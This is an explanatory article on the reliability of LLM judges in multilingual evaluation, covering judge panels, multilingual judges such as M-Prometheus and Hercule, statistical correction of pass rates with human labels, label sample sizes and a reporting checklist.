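A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The accuracy of a panel of judges trained on similar text probably falls between these two figures.

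Panels are rare in multilingual research. Of the 33 papers surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ten used GPT models as their sole judges and only one combined the verdicts of several judges.

Fu and Liu tested a panel of Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. The table compares the panel's consistency across languages, measured by kappa on yes/no verdicts, with that of its members:

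| Task | Worst member | Panel | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The panel usually did much better than its worst member, but it beat the best one on only two of the five tasks. When scores ran from 1 to 5, it never beat the best member. A panel is therefore useful when a team doesn't know which judge to trust. If the team has human labels, it could use them to find the best judge and might do better with that one alone. All the answers in this test were correct, so it didn't measure how well the panel recognises bad ones.

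Agreement between judges does not prove that they are right. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared two ways of getting advice about personal problems from a model. In one, the model answered in a language such as Korean and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, the model answered in English after being told to act as a native speaker of that language. GPT-4o rated the English texts from 1 to 5 for directness, formality, emotional expressiveness, concreteness and attention to other people's feelings.

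Claude Sonnet 5 then rated answers to 100 of the 600 questions with the same rubrics. It agreed with GPT-4o on which kind of advice scored higher in 58 of 60 comparisons, one for each of the five qualities in each of 12 languages. The sizes of the differences were also correlated between the two judges, at 0.89. This is good evidence that the findings don't depend on GPT-4o's peculiarities.

Agreement between the two judges is much weaker evidence that either was right about the style. Both read the same English text, so if a translation had turned a polite Korean sentence into a neutral English one, both would have rated it neutral. A Korean speaker reading the original might have disagreed. The study had no human raters, and Won and Hu say future work should use people from the relevant linguistic and cultural backgrounds.

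The 58 matches are also based on averages over many responses, so two judges can agree that one set of advice is more formal on average and still disagree about many individual answers. The 60 comparisons are not independent tests either, because most of the differences pointed the same way in nearly every language.

Disagreement between judges may be more useful than agreement, because it shows which responses native speakers should check first. They should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, or they will miss the mistakes that all the judges share.

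### Judges trained for many languages

Another approach is to train a judge specifically for multilingual grading. M-Prometheus, a family of open judges, was trained on examples of grading in several languages. In the scores published by Zhou and colleagues, its 14-billion-parameter version still scored the same replies differently across languages. Averaged over the four types of task, its scores ranged from 2.50 in Italian to 3.18 in Hindi. This 0.68-point range was wider than that of any of the three general-purpose judges (0.48 to 0.61).

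M-Prometheus picked the better of two replies on chat and safety items 83% of the time, the same as Llama 3.1 70B and less often than Qwen2.5 72B (88%). This is a respectable result, since both of those models are about five times larger. But its accuracy on safety items fell from 78% in English to 67% in Hebrew.

Hercule, an 8-billion-parameter judge, covers Bengali, French, German, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. According to the survey of 33 papers, it usually did better than much larger models that had no special training. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.78, depending on the language, and agreed with GPT-4o's scores at a kappa of 0.69 to 0.75. Separate versions for each language did better than one trained on all six.

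Hercule performed best when it had a reference answer to compare with the response. Without one, its kappa with GPT-4o fell to 0.63–0.68. Relying on a reference is a drawback when grading tone, because many different responses can have the right tone. High agreement with GPT-4o is also good evidence of accuracy only if GPT-4o itself judges well in Telugu or Urdu.

The Spanish and Basque judges that Zubiaga and colleagues trained have the same limitation, since their best correlation, 0.73, was with GPT-4o's intended scores rather than human scores. Specialised training can make a small, cheap judge behave like a large one, but the small judge may also reproduce the large one's mistakes.

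### Correcting a pass rate with human labels

If native speakers label a sample of responses, evaluators can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its pass rate. They need two numbers:

- **Sensitivity:** the share of good responses that the judge passes
- **Specificity:** the share of bad responses that the judge fails

The judge's observed pass rate includes the good responses it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

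observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving this for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, according to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). It can estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a method for calculating the uncertainty.

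In a hypothetical example, a judge passes 80% of responses in both English and Zulu. Its sensitivity is 0.95 in both languages, but its specificity is 0.90 in English and only 0.60 in Zulu.

- **English:** (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.85, or about 82%
- **Zulu:** (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%

The benchmark would have shown a tie, although the model is nine points worse in Zulu. Out of 1,000 Zulu responses, about 727 are good. The judge passes 691 of these and 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800.

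The correction can raise or lower the reported pass rate. This Zulu judge overstates any true pass rate below 89% and understates any above it. It also shrinks the differences between models. If two models' true pass rates are 95% and 50%, the judge reports about 92% and 68%, so a gap of 45 points shrinks to about 25. Two models tested in the same language are still ranked correctly if the judge has the same error rates for both.

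That condition often fails. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 labelled pairs, then applied the correction to the model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this assumes constant error rates across all of those pairs.

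In multilingual grading, that assumption rules out using English labels to correct Zulu scores. It also makes using formality labels to correct sarcasm scores risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one labelled sample for several models requires the judge to treat them all alike. A judge that is lenient with its own responses therefore needs a separate labelled sample for them.

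The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If a judge passes good and bad responses equally often, the sum is exactly 1, and its verdicts can't be used to estimate how many responses are good.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids the division. In its simplest form, it takes the average human score minus the average judge score in the labelled sample and adds this difference to the judge's score for the whole benchmark. If people pass 75% of the sample and the judge passes 84% of it, the correction is −9 points, and an overall score of 80% becomes 71%. The method also works with partial scores such as MaXIFE's 0.7. The sample must represent the responses being corrected, so every model needs its own sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works when the share of bad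 responses in the sample differs from the share in the benchmark, as long as they are equally hard to recognise in both.

Both methods treat the human label as correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed way to settle disagreements. For tone, that means at least a majority vote, since otherwise a single rater with an unusual sense of humour would decide which Zulu responses are labelled funny.

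### What 100 labels buy

If a judge agrees with people on 95 of 100 responses, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate is about 89–98%. A judge at 89% makes more than five times as many mistakes as one at 98%. With 400 responses and the same agreement rate, the interval narrows to about 92–97%.

Comparing languages takes more labels. With 100 labels in each language, a difference between 95% agreement in English and 90% in Zulu could easily be due to chance. A team would need about 430 labels per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size.

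Specificity is even harder to measure because failures are rare. If a random sample of 100 contains five failures and the judge catches three, its estimated specificity is 60%, but the confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. For the Zulu example, even 20 labelled failures would leave an interval of 36% to 81%. The corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from 52% to 80%, even ignoring uncertainty about sensitivity.

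With a weak judge, it can be better to ignore the judge altogether. The variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues makes this clear. The table assumes a random sample of 100 labels in each language and a very large number of responses that only the judge has graded:

| | English | Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected pass rate | 82% | 73% |
| Margin of error, judge with correction | ±5 points | ±11 points |
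| Margin of error, the 100 human labels alone | ±7 points | ±9 points |

The judge makes the English estimate more precise, but in Zulu a team would do better to report the pass rate among the 100 human labels alone. A refined version of prediction-powered inference can automatically give the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels, half for good responses and half for bad ones, narrow the interval to less than 10 points from end to end. The example is unusually favourable because the judge passes 30% of all responses and also 30% of bad ones. The corrected pass rate is therefore zero, and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. If the same judge passed 80% of responses, 200 labels would give an interval about 17 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 would take almost 600 labels.

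They also suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then calculating how many good and bad responses to include in the rest. This uses the labels more efficiently, but nobody knows which responses are bad until people have labelled them. Researchers can look for likely failures among the responses the judge rejected, but they must then adjust for that choice, because a sample of only rejected responses would make every judge's specificity look perfect.

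The cost of labeling rises quickly with the number of languages. Collecting 100 labels for each of MaXIFE's 15 judge-graded instructions in all 23 languages would take 34,500 labels even with a single rater, which few teams will pay for. A more realistic plan is to group similar instructions, label more responses in the languages where the judge is likely to be weak, and publish no separate tone score for languages that nobody has checked.

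### A checklist for reporting

The survey of 33 papers ends with four recommendations: test the judge in every language where it is used, keep people involved, check whether a simpler metric would do as well, and consider cultural and practical differences as well as language. Its accompanying checklist asks researchers to report, among other things:

- whether they used more than one judge
- which languages they tested the judge in, and which they didn't
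- confidence estimates for each language
- whether people graded at least some responses in each language
- how they chose the raters, and how well the raters know the language and subject
- how they dealt with disagreement between raters

The survey gives examples of why such basic questions are necessary. One team built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and cited earlier work on such models' multilingual ability instead of testing the judge. The survey also recommends keeping simple, older measures of text overlap alongside the judge where reference answers exist, because they can reveal a response in the wrong language variety.

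A team could answer yes to every question on the checklist and still report high agreement for a judge that passed every response on style and tone. Researchers should also publish the number of style and tone failures in each language and how many the judge caught.
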